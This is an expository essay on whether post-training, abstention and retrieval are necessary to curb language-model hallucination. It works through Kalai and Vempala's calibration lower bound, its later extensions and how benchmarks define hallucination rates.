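# Are post-training, abstention and retrieval necessary against hallucination in language models, or only helpful?

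## The terms of the dispute

Large language models are programs that generate text after training on very large collections of it. Researchers call a plausible but false statement produced by such a model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it returned "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". The true date is in autumn, but even a reader who didn't know that could tell that something was wrong, since at most one of three different dates can be right. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this pattern confabulation, and treats incompatible answers to one repeated question as a sign that the model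 has no stable belief behind any of them.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well must invent facts of this kind at a certain rate. Some people conclude that developers have to respond with feedback training, abstention and retrieval. Others think that better data, better pretraining or a different architecture could achieve the same result, and a third group doubts that the usual measures are enough. Much of this disagreement arises because "calibrated", "hallucination rate" and "necessary" each have more than one meaning in the literature, so a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

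### Training and the proposed measures

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give the text in a large corpus the highest probability they can, which produces a base model. Given the words "Adam Kalai was born on", a base model continues with a date, as text of that sort usually does.

Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One aim is to turn a system that completes text into one that does not confidently state falsehoods.

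Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training that trains a model to give answers that people prefer, or that a second model, trained to predict people's judgements, scores highly. RLHF does not directly reward truth. If raters prefer a confidently stated date to an admission of ignorance, it will train the model to give a date, whether or not it is correct.

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Developers can produce it with or without training. They can encourage it in the prompt. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints a sample benchmark question with the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Developers can also impose abstention through a procedure around the model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai,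 Nachum and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question twice, asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and recorded an abstention if they did not.

Retrieval augmentation gives the model documents from a search to use in its answer. It is not strictly a kind of post-training, because a developer can attach a search tool without changing the model's parameters (though developers may also post-train a model to search well). Showing that retrieval is necessary therefore would not show that post-training is necessary. Kalai and Vempala point out that their analysis supports consulting a database of facts when answering even if the database comes entirely from the training data, since a model of limited capacity may fail to store everything in that data.

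### Arbitrary and systematic facts

The proof concerns only arbitrary facts, which Kalai and Vempala define as facts that cannot be inferred from any rule or pattern in the training data. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If the training data does not mention the lunch, a model cannot infer it from the rest of the data. A stranger's birthday is also arbitrary. A systematic fact, by contrast, follows from a learnable rule. For example, a model that has learned how numbers are ordered can judge that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair in training.

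Models get systematic facts wrong too, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. A better model fixed that error, but it could not supply a birthday that the corpus never mentions.

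Arbitrary facts can be well known. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anyone's, but it appears so often in text that large models seldom get it wrong. Titles of books and articles are also arbitrary, but Kalai and Vempala expect most of them to appear several times in a large corpus, so they find no statistical reason why a model should have to invent references. They suspect that models do so because of limited capacity. There is also no sharp line between arbitrary and systematic facts. What someone ate for lunch is arbitrary, but it becomes fairly systematic if they eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and a model could learn the habit.

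### Two senses of calibration

The usual illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster, an example Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days on which she announces a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model has confidence calibration if about 70% of the answers in which it is 70% confident are right.

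The proof uses a different property, distributional calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for any probability *z*, the pieces of information it generates with probability *z* also occur, on average, with frequency *z* in natural text. Miscalibration is how far the model departs from that match.

A forecaster whose probabilities are calibrated can still make false statements if she has to name a single outcome. Suppose it rains on a random 30% of days and she cannot tell which. If she announces "30% chance of rain" every morning, she is perfectly calibrated and never asserts anything false, although her forecasts are not very useful. Now suppose that each morning she must write either "it will rain" or "it will stay dry", and must predict rain as often as it appears in past records. She writes "it will rain" on a random 30% of days. The frequencies match, but she is wrong on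 42% of days (on 21% she predicts rain and it stays dry, and on another 21% she predicts a dry day and it rains). Similarly, a base model can spread its probability sensibly over 365 possible birthdays, but when it generates text it has to print one of them.

A model that says "I don't know" in the right places can therefore be well calibrated in the confidence sense and badly calibrated in the distributional one. Suppose that in the training text a question about a little-known person's birthday is followed by a date nine times in ten and by "I don't know" once. A model that replies "I don't know" whenever it lacks the date gives that reply a probability of 100%, where the text has 10%. Its confidence may be accurate, but it imitates the text poorly. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a machine with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know"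 to everything else. It makes no errors, and by their theorem it must be far from calibrated in the distributional sense. The *Nature* article accordingly says that aligned models, meaning those trained further to avoid falsehoods, "should be poorly calibrated". This refers to distributional calibration and is not a recommendation of overconfidence.

Published accounts do conflate the two senses of calibration. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* presents hallucination as a consequence of calibration, citing Kalai and Vempala, and then defines a calibrated model as one whose confidence matches the chance that its statement is true. Together, these claims would mean that accurate confidence causes false statements, which the theorem does not imply. Kalai and Vempala contribute to some of the confusion by reprinting an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is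 well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, and offering it as the pattern their model suggests. They acknowledge in the caption that the chart measures calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the generative calibration they study, so it is at best suggestive evidence for a claim about the distribution of generated statements.

### What a hallucination rate measures

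Suppose two models each face the same 100 factual questions, and every reply is correct, wrong or an abstention. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 10 | 15 |
| Declined | 20 | 45 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 80% | 55% |
| Error rate (wrong out of all questions) | 10% | 15% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 12.5% | 27.3% |
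| Wrong share of all non-correct responses | 33.3% | 25% |

Model A has three different "hallucination rates", from 10% to 33.3%, for the same behaviour. It ranks better on the first two error measures but worse on the last, which excludes correct answers and covers only the cases where a model fails to give one. That last measure reflects a model's tendency to guess rather than how often a user will encounter a falsehood.

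Current benchmarks use all three denominators and give the resulting rates similar names. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions, divides hallucinated responses by all responses. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the denominator in one of its two rates, and *FactNet* (2026) likewise counts only the queries that the model did not refuse. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The choice of denominator hardly matters for a model that nearly always answers. In the *FactNet* test, GPT-4o refused between 2.1% and 3.5% of queries, depending on the language group, so its error rate would be almost the same over all questions as over answered ones. The choice matters a great deal once developers train models to abstain, which is the case the dispute is about.

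OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model is slightly less accurate, but its error rate over all questions is 49 percentage points lower. The difference in error rate is about 22 points among answered questions (76% against 54%) and about 65 points by the *AA-Omniscience* formula (99% against 33%). A writer could accurately describe the newer model as a modest improvement or a dramatic one, depending on which error rate they use.

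Longer answers are also harder to classify because they can mix true and false claims. Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one, though they accept that degrees of error would be more natural for such responses. *HalluScore* found more partial hallucination in Claude Opus, whose answers averaged about 25 words, than in OpenAI's o3, whose answers averaged about five. However, o3 had one of the highest rates of factual hallucination in the test, above 80%. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* concludes that no widely accepted metric fully captures hallucination.

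### Four questions inside "necessary"

The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports OpenAI as holding that hallucinations will always be part of language models. Kalai and colleagues, three of the four of them at OpenAI when they wrote, put the opposite in a heading: hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala's own wording is milder than their title, since they conclude that good predictors "may require post-training" for certain facts. To say that post-training, abstention and retrieval are necessary could be to answer yes to any of these questions:

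1. Must a model that rarely hallucinates depart from the distribution of its training text?
2. Must that departure come after pretraining?
3. Is any single measure indispensable?
4. Are the measures together sufficient?

The proof bears most directly on whether a departure has to happen, and even there only for arbitrary facts. Whether the departure must come later, in post-training, is a separate question, since a developer might instead change the corpus or train from the start on something other than pure prediction. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues deny that cleaning the corpus and adding abstentions to it would resolve most hallucinations, while Kalai and Vempala allow that changes to pretraining might be enough to correct invented references. The question is meaningful only if pretraining is defined as a stage in time, because if "post-training" covers any training for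 a goal other than prediction, whenever it takes place, the departure comes from post-training by definition.

Whether a measure is necessary depends on whether the others could replace it, and that can vary with the question. If a person's birthday is on a public web page, a model can avoid stating it wrongly by searching for it or by abstaining, though only the search answers the question. If the birthday isn't recorded anywhere, the search finds nothing, and the model has to guess or abstain.

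A necessary measure may not be sufficient, because it may still leave many errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model with a search tool still gains by guessing when the search fails, so long as its graders give no credit for abstaining. A low error rate is not enough to show sufficiency either, since a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but has zero coverage, meaning it answers no questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as answering as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. Anyone who claims that a set of measures is sufficient should therefore report both the error rate and the coverage at which the model achieves it.

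## The statistical lower bound on hallucination

For arbitrary facts, there is a mathematical answer to one of these four questions, whether a model that rarely hallucinates has to depart from the distribution of its training text. Kalai and Vempala (STOC 2024) consider a base model that generates statements without a prompt, and prove a lower bound on the share of those statements that are false. The bound is the singleton rate minus three amounts: the model's miscalibration, a term for the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, and a term for chance in the sampling of the training data. The singleton rate is the share of training items whose fact appears exactly once in the corpus.

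hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − Mis − (3/γ) × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − √(6 ln(6/γ) ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training documents and Mis is the miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − γ, so γ is the chance that it fails, and anyone applying the theorem can choose it. With γ at 0.01, for 99% confidence, the third term is 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods and the last is less than 7/√*n*. (Kalai and Vempala write δ for the failure probability, while Kalai and colleagues use δ for miscalibration in their 2025 paper. Below, γ always means the failure probability and Mis the miscalibration.)

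The inequality holds for every training algorithm and architecture, because the proof uses only the probabilities a model gives to statements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate it with posts about who ate what, where and when. If half of such posts occurred only once in the corpus, a calibrated model would make up about half of the posts it generated of this kind. The lower bound can differ between kinds of fact, and a version of the theorem for several kinds gives each its own singleton rate and miscalibration.

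### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

The theorem uses the singleton rate to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source was not in the training data. Nobody can observe this probability directly. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 birthday notices in a corpus name a person who appears in no other notice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next notice will name somebody new is then 250/1,000, or 25%.

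We can use a corpus to estimate how much lies outside it by removing each notice in turn and treating the other 999 as the corpus. The removed notice is new to that corpus if no other notice names the same person, that is, if it is a singleton. This is true of 250 of the 1,000 notices. The singleton rate therefore equals, on average, the missing mass of a corpus that is one document shorter, and the extra document changes the average by at most 1/*n*.

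The estimate works for any distribution of facts, however uneven. It is also stable, since replacing one document changes the number of singletons by at most two. In the version of the result that Kalai and Vempala use, the estimate is within about 7.3/√*n* of the true missing mass 99% of the time. That margin is 23 percentage points for 1,000 notices, which is close to useless, but less than one point for a million.

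### Calibration over statements

To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala sort statements into bins according to the probability the model gives them, then average the true frequencies within each bin. Mis is the largest difference, over any set of statements, between the total probability under these averages and the total probability under the model. They work with statements because calibration over single words can be nearly meaningless. Trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish, so people didn't worry much about their hallucinations.

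An invented example shows how calibration and hallucination trade off. Suppose there are a million possible statements. Of these, 1,000 are true and equally common, and the corpus contains 800 of them. The missing mass is then 20%, and nothing in the corpus helps identify the other 200 true statements. Three possible models compare as follows:

| Model | Probability on statements in the corpus | Hallucination rate | Mis |
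|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats statements from the corpus and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Puts 80% on the corpus and spreads 20% over all other statements | 80% | 19.996% | 0 |
| Gives every possible statement the same probability | 0.08% | 99.9% | 0 |

A model that only repeats its training corpus never hallucinates, but its miscalibration equals the missing mass. A model that spreads its probability evenly over everything is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong, so good calibration does not prevent hallucination. The theorem bounds the hallucination rate only from below.

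The theorem also depends on calibration, which is a different property from predicting well. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that prints "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model, so it hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its log-loss, the standard measure of predictive error, is at most log 100 higher than the ordinary model's. That is under seven bits per document, which is very little for a long document. A model can therefore have low loss and rarely hallucinate. Ordinary training would be unlikely to stop at such a model, though, because printing "yay" less often would lower the loss further.

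### The proof

In reality, the facts exist before anyone trains a model on some of them. The proof instead fixes the corpus and the model first, then draws the remaining facts from the possibilities that the corpus leaves open. Both orders give the same probabilities, but the second makes it clear that the model's guesses cannot have been based on the remaining facts.

By assumption, the corpus contains only true statements, so every false statement is unseen. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability the model assigns to unseen statements minus the probability it assigns to unseen true statements. The proof has to show that the first probability is large and the second is small.

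A perfectly calibrated model gives each statement the average true frequency of its bin. If no bin contains both seen and unseen statements, the total probability of the unseen statements equals the missing mass. A mixed bin can reduce this total, because averaging can move probability from unseen statements to seen ones. On average, the total reduction is at most the number of seen statements times the highest expected frequency of any single unseen statement. That product is tiny when unseen statements are far more numerous than seen ones and none has a much higher expected frequency than the rest. Miscalibration can lower the total further, but by at most Mis.

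Every unseen statement has the same chance of being true, and that chance is no higher than the ratio of facts to falsehoods. However the model distributes its guesses, the expected probability it puts on unseen truths cannot exceed this ratio. In the example above, only 200 of the 999,200 unseen statements are true, so a model that spreads 20% of its probability over the unseen statements produces an unseen truth about 0.004% of the time.

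The two losses together average at most twice the ratio of facts to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala turn this average into a guarantee with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be many times its average. This step produces the factor 3/γ. The square-root term comes from replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate.

Markov's inequality gives a loose bound. In the invented world, the third term is 0.30 at 99% confidence. This exceeds the missing mass, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound there, even though the model in the second row hallucinates 20% of the time. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require 30,000 falsehoods for every fact. Kalai and Vempala have in mind statements about things like citations and lunches, where the number of false combinations grows exponentially with the number of details.

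### The assumptions, and what happens without them

Kalai and Vempala assume error-free training data, but they could drop this assumption with some extra notation. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with realistic data because errors in the corpus give a model more falsehoods to repeat.

The assumption that documents are independent draws from a source that never changes matters more, because without it the singleton rate may no longer track the missing mass. If a web crawler saved every page twice, the corpus would contain no singletons, although it would leave out just as much as before. Conversely, if developers kept only one report of each fact, every fact would become a singleton and the formula would give a floor near 100%, however complete the corpus was. Kalai and Vempala note that developers do make some effort to remove duplicates. A singleton count is therefore only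 informative if it reflects how often separate sources mention a fact. Kalai and Vempala treat changes in the world after training as a further cause of hallucination, outside their model.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" assumes one fact per document, partly for convenience, but concedes that documents with several facts might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case the bound would not apply. Facts can also overlap. A report that Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday implies that she has eaten there at some point, so a model could correctly state the second fact without having seen it written down.

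The proof also assumes that falsehoods far outnumber facts. If the model had to choose between "yes" and "no", a random guess would be right half the time, and most of the probability it put on unseen statements could easily go to true ones. The third term would then be larger than 1, making the bound vacuous.

Kalai and Vempala call the last assumption, regularity, the most important. In its strict form, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data, and all have the same expected frequency. Some facts can still be much more common than others. For instance, strict regularity holds if the true statements are chosen at random and then assigned very unequal frequencies in a random order. It excludes patterns that would let a model pick out likely truths, such as a person eating the same lunch every day.

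A relaxed version allows the most probable unseen statement to be up to *r* times as probable as the average one, and multiplies the third term by *r*. Birthdays need this version. Suppose a corpus gives the birthdays of half of all people. For those people, the other 364 dates are certainly false, while for everyone else each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. The highest chance is about twice the average, so *r* is about 2. If many people ate predictably, *r* would be so large that the bound would no longer guarantee any hallucination, and Kalai and Vempala accept that models might then actually hallucinate less. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but some have predictably higher frequencies than others, the third term must also be multiplied by *n*.

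Finally, the model receives no prompt. A prompt that contains the relevant facts can make hallucination unnecessary. Other prompts make it almost certain, such as a request to complete a sentence that begins with "The 15 Elves of San Salami", who do not exist.

### Why the floor cannot be much higher

Kalai and Vempala also show that this lower bound cannot be raised by much in general. They construct a training algorithm that memorises the corpus and counts its singletons. With probability equal to the singleton rate, the resulting model generates a random unseen statement, and otherwise it repeats a random fact from the corpus. The model in the second row of the table behaves this way.

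Such a model hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, since it generates statements outside the corpus only that often. Its miscalibration is also close to zero, at most 3√(ln(4/γ) ÷ *n*) with probability 1 − γ. Calibration alone therefore cannot force a hallucination rate much above the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that the algorithm is neither efficient nor a good language model. Real base models may hallucinate considerably more, for reasons the theorem leaves out, such as limited capacity.

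### From generating statements to recognising valid ones

The original theorem covers only facts without any pattern. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues derived a more general inequality, which applies to errors of every kind, from misspellings to wrong birthdays, by comparing generation with an easier task they call Is-It-Valid.

The task consists of sorting a list of statements. Half of the list comes from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and the other half consists of errors picked at random from all plausible ones. Any language model can do the sorting. One simply labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of the list that the model sorts wrongly in this way, err the share of errors among the statements it generates, and |V| the number of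 valid statements. Then:

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − Mis

Mis is now simpler than before. It is the difference between the share of training statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above the same threshold. An auditor can estimate it easily from samples of the training statements and the output, whereas Kalai and Vempala admit that their measure is computationally intractable for many models.

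The inequality follows from the two ways the model can misclassify a statement. First, it may accept an error. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as they appear among the random errors on the list. Second, it may reject a valid statement. The shares of output and training text below the threshold differ by at most Mis, so the model generates rejected statements about as often as they appear in the training text. Rejected valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of all output, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the rejected output must be errors. The rates of the two kinds of misclassification add up to twice the overall misclassification rate, because valid statements and errors each make up half of the list.

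The inequality explains why base models rarely misspell words but often invent birthdays. A good model can tell correct spelling from incorrect, so err_iiv is close to zero and there is no floor. But if a person does not appear in the corpus, the model can do no better than chance at telling their correct birthday from an incorrect one, so err_iiv is about a half and the floor is close to 1.

Kalai and colleagues also give a reason to expect a small Mis after pretraining. Suppose one multiplied the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some factor, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. The rate at which the training loss changes as this factor moves away from 1 equals Mis, apart from its sign. If Mis is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough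 to make such an adjustment and that the optimiser reaches it. It covers calibration only at the single threshold, which is a much weaker condition than calibration at every probability but is enough for the inequality.

A separate result covers multiple-choice questions, where falsehoods do not greatly outnumber truths. If each question has exactly one right answer among *C* options, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest misclassification rate achievable by any model of the given type. This bound has no calibration term, so it applies to uncalibrated models too. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must get at least half of the completions wrong.

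### Prompts, abstentions and birthdays

The original theorem had no room for questions or for "I don't know", both of which are central to the dispute. Kalai and colleagues add them in a second theorem. For each question, nature picks one correct answer at random from a fixed set, independently of all other questions. The training text responds to the question with the correct answer some of the time and with "I don't know" the rest of the time. A singleton is now a question that the corpus answers exactly once, ignoring any abstentions. With probability at least 99%:

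err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n* − Mis

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions. The proof is in the supplement to the *Nature* article, where Kalai and colleagues again treat the world as settling the unseen answers only after training. Suppose a model, used as a sorter, accepts 65 of the 365 possible birthdays for a person missing from the corpus. There is then a 300 in 365 chance that it has rejected the true date, and on average it has accepted a share of 65/365 of the false ones. These add up to 1, and they would do so for any other number of accepted dates. Since each half of the list counts equally, the expected misclassification rate is always a half. Doubling it, as the inequality requires, gives the whole of the missing mass.

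The remaining difficulty is that one very common question could dominate the result by chance. This is unlikely, because the corpus almost certainly contains an answer to any question that the source answers often.

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and no miscalibration, the term 2/|E| is about 0.005, and the floor depends mainly on the number of training items. The last column gives an upper limit, at the same 99% confidence, on the error rate of a calibrated algorithm that Kalai and colleagues construct to show that the floor could not be much higher.

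| Training items | Sampling term | Guaranteed floor | Upper limit for the constructed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

The theorem guarantees an error rate of only about 0.08 with a million items and about 0.18 with a hundred million. Below roughly 330,000 items it guarantees nothing. In their April 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues give a simpler rule: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This rule is approximately right for very large corpora. For smaller ones, the gap between the lower bound and the upper limit mostly reflects what the proof can establish, and there is no reason to think that small corpora lead to fewer hallucinations.

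The 20% is also a share of training items, which can differ greatly from a share of people. In a corpus of a million birthday items, 200,000 might each name a person who appears only once, while the other 800,000 cover 40,000 celebrities with 20 mentions each. The singleton rate is then 20%, although 83% of the people are singletons. The error rate likewise weights questions by how often they come up, so a model that knows the celebrities' birthdays gets most questions right.

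The older theorem is much weaker for birthdays. There are 364 falsehoods for every fact, so its third term at 99% confidence is 300/364, or 0.82, even with perfect regularity. The theorem would therefore guarantee nothing for a singleton rate of 0.20, whatever the size of the corpus. The newer theorem is stronger because it assumes that the answers are independent, which allows a tighter inequality than Markov's.

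The constructed algorithm also shows why a model trained on a corpus with many abstentions can still guess. When the corpus doesn't contain the answer to a question, the algorithm outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the source does for that question, and otherwise outputs a random date. If the source abstains one time in ten on such a question, the model does too, and it guesses the other nine times.

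The *Nature* version keeps the Is-It-Valid inequality as its main theorem and puts the singleton result in the Methods section. The supplement slightly strengthens the upper limit by showing that the constructed algorithm is calibrated at every threshold, not just the one in the inequality.

### Innovation

These theorems tie hallucination to calibration, which leaves open whether a developer could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, address this within Kalai and Vempala's original framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement not in its training data. Anyone with the training data and the model can measure this rate without knowing the true distribution of facts.

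Every statement in the corpus is true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate, meaning that it produces statements missing from the corpus. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse almost always holds. A model that innovates at all has a positive hallucination rate with probability at least 1 − *K*/|U|, where *K* is the largest number of true statements that the world could contain and |U| is the number of statements missing from the corpus.

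They also identify two situations in which the original bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing. The first is when unseen statements are not assumed to have equal expected frequencies. The deduction for the ratio of facts to falsehoods then grows with the corpus and cancels the whole bound once *n* exceeds about |U|/*K*. In the invented world with 1,000 truths, this happens at about 1,000 documents. Someone could take this to mean that a large enough corpus would end hallucination. The second is when the required confidence is very high, with γ below 2*K*/|U|. The original bound is then vacuous even under both regularity conditions.

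Their own main bound avoids the dependence on *n*. With probability at least 1 − γ, provided that γ is larger than *K*/|U|:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(γ|U|))

In the invented world, this means with 99% confidence that at least about 90% of what the model generates from outside the corpus is false. More training data does not change this so long as the model keeps innovating. There is also a proof, for still higher confidence, that the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by *K* + 1, with probability at least 1 − *K*/|U|. If the model spreads its guesses thinly, at most *K* of the statements it chooses can be true. If it puts a large share on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

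Das and Srivastava get a much weaker result when they return from innovation to missing mass. For a calibrated model, they can show only that the innovation rate is at least the missing mass divided by *K* + 1. Without the assumption of equal expected frequencies, a single unseen statement could carry all of the missing mass and share a bin with *K* seen ones, and averaging would then move nearly all of that probability to the seen statements. In the invented world, the missing mass of 20% guarantees an innovation rate of only 0.02%, which a miscalibration of 0.0002 would cancel. With as many facts as the real world has, the guaranteed rate would be negligible. Das and Srivastava fairly describe this as recovering Kalai and Vempala's conclusion qualitatively under weaker assumptions, but the original bound, where it applies, is still the useful one for estimating how large the minimum hallucination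 rate is.

More importantly, a model can be uncalibrated and still hallucinate. It could overstate the frequency of one famous fact and understate that of another while generating unseen statements as often as before. To hallucinate less within this framework, it has to put less probability on unseen statements, and to rule out hallucination completely, it has to generate only statements that appear in the corpus.

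That conclusion holds only for arbitrary facts. A model counts as innovating even when it correctly adds two numbers that never appear together in its training data, or rewords a sentence it has seen. To allow for rewording, Das and Srivastava also test a "semantic" innovation rate, which counts a statement only if a separate program finds no close match for it in the corpus.

Das and Srivastava's experiments use n-gram models, which predict each word from a few preceding ones. In one, they trained the models on a sample from 10,000 records listing a person's name, date of birth, birthplace, education and employment. Every record a model generated that was not in its training sample was also absent from the full set, so the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. In another, they trained models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked a human judge and four language models whether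 each generated text could be a review. The share of rejected texts closely tracked both innovation rates. However, this test measures whether a text is a plausible review, so it has little bearing on false statements that sound right. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

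## The case that prediction alone cannot suffice

The bound concerns base models, so it takes further premises to conclude that developers have to do something more than pretrain. The strongest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards distributional calibration, so a well-trained base model will be close to calibrated.
2. A calibrated model generates falsehoods about arbitrary facts at roughly the singleton rate or above.
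3. For some kinds of fact, that rate is too high for the model to be useful.
4. Something other than better prediction therefore has to move the model away from calibration on those facts.
5. This has to happen after pretraining.

Statement 4 follows from the three premises above it. Statement 5 is a further step, and the theorems do not prove it.

### Why better prediction leads to calibration

The rescaling argument by Kalai and colleagues supports the claim about pretraining, and an invented example shows how much the adjustment can matter. Let A be the set of statements to which a model gives a probability above the threshold 1/|E|. Suppose that 80% of the training distribution falls in A and that the other 20% consists of arbitrary facts the model has no way of knowing. A cautious model puts 99% of its output in A, so its miscalibration is 0.19. Now multiply the model's probability for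 every statement in A by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average training loss changes by

ln(1 + 0.99(*s* − 1)) − 0.8 ln *s*

At *s* = 1, the slope of this expression is 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, which is the miscalibration. Because the slope is positive, making *s* slightly smaller lowers the loss. The loss keeps falling until *s* is about 0.04, where the model puts 80% of its output in A and 20% outside it, as the training text does. If the statements outside A are strangers' birthdays, nearly all of that 20% is false, so the model's hallucination rate has risen from about 1% to about 20% even though it predicts text better.

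The whole adjustment saves only about 0.6 bits per document, but nothing in the ordinary training objective pulls the other way.

The argument doesn't show that a real training run gets close to the minimum of the loss. Kalai and Vempala add that simple corrections after training can both calibrate any uncalibrated predictor and improve its accuracy, as measured by the usual loss. They also cite Błasiok and colleagues, who argue that calibration arises as a by-product of minimising loss in deep neural networks, though for a different architecture and notion of calibration. The premise is plausible for large language models but remains partly an extrapolation.

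### From a floor to a need

Calibration causes falsehoods only when the model also lacks knowledge. Kalai and colleagues note that a base model identical to its training distribution would be perfectly calibrated, and would make no errors if the training text contained none. They set this case aside because it would take too much data. When they extend the theorem to questions, they assume that users ask the same questions, in the same proportions, as appear in the training text. They call this assumption unrealistic, but expect a mismatch to increase the error rate.

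There is little evidence on whether the singleton rate is too high for practical use. Kalai and Vempala's figure of one half, for posts about lunches, is hypothetical. They argue that larger corpora may not solve the problem, because in many power-law distributions a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. They also suggest that documents such as the minutes of public meetings contain many unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else. However, people may rarely ask about such facts.

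Not all the harms that Kalai and Vempala cite fit the argument either. One example is a $5,000 fine for lawyers who submitted research containing invented court cases. Real court cases, like books and articles, are presumably mentioned in several documents, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate references of that sort. The premise is more convincing for personal details, local events and obscure records.

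If the premises hold, the model's output has to depart from calibration, but its parameters need not change. Kalai and colleagues apply their analysis to language models that reason or search as well as to plain ones. A developer could leave a base model as it is and add a program that blocks doubtful answers. The whole system would then be miscalibrated, even though the model inside it would predict text as well as before. Such a program could build on several studies cited by Kalai and Vempala, in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state, its probabilities or its answers to further questions. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict between these studies and their theorem, because even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text.

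The main support for the claim that the departure must come after pretraining is that developers currently make it then. Kalai and Vempala come close to asserting that this order is necessary. They allow that a change to pretraining might correct invented references, but add that it "will not address other types of arbitrary facts" for which singletons are common. They offer no proof of this, and elsewhere they are more careful. They say only that good predictors "may" need post-training, and they warn in their introduction that the result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

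Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only in base models that fit the wider distribution of text well without having learned all the facts in it. A base model that only repeats its corpus is an exception.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

Kalai and Vempala illustrate the trade-off between hallucination and calibration with OpenAI's charts of GPT-4, which show that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts only as evidence that base models are often calibrated while post-trained models may not be.

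The charts measure confidence calibration on a four-option multiple-choice test, not the distributional calibration in the theorem. Kalai and colleagues' separate bound for multiple-choice questions has no calibration term, so their theory gives no reason to expect that a model must lose calibration to make fewer errors on such a test.

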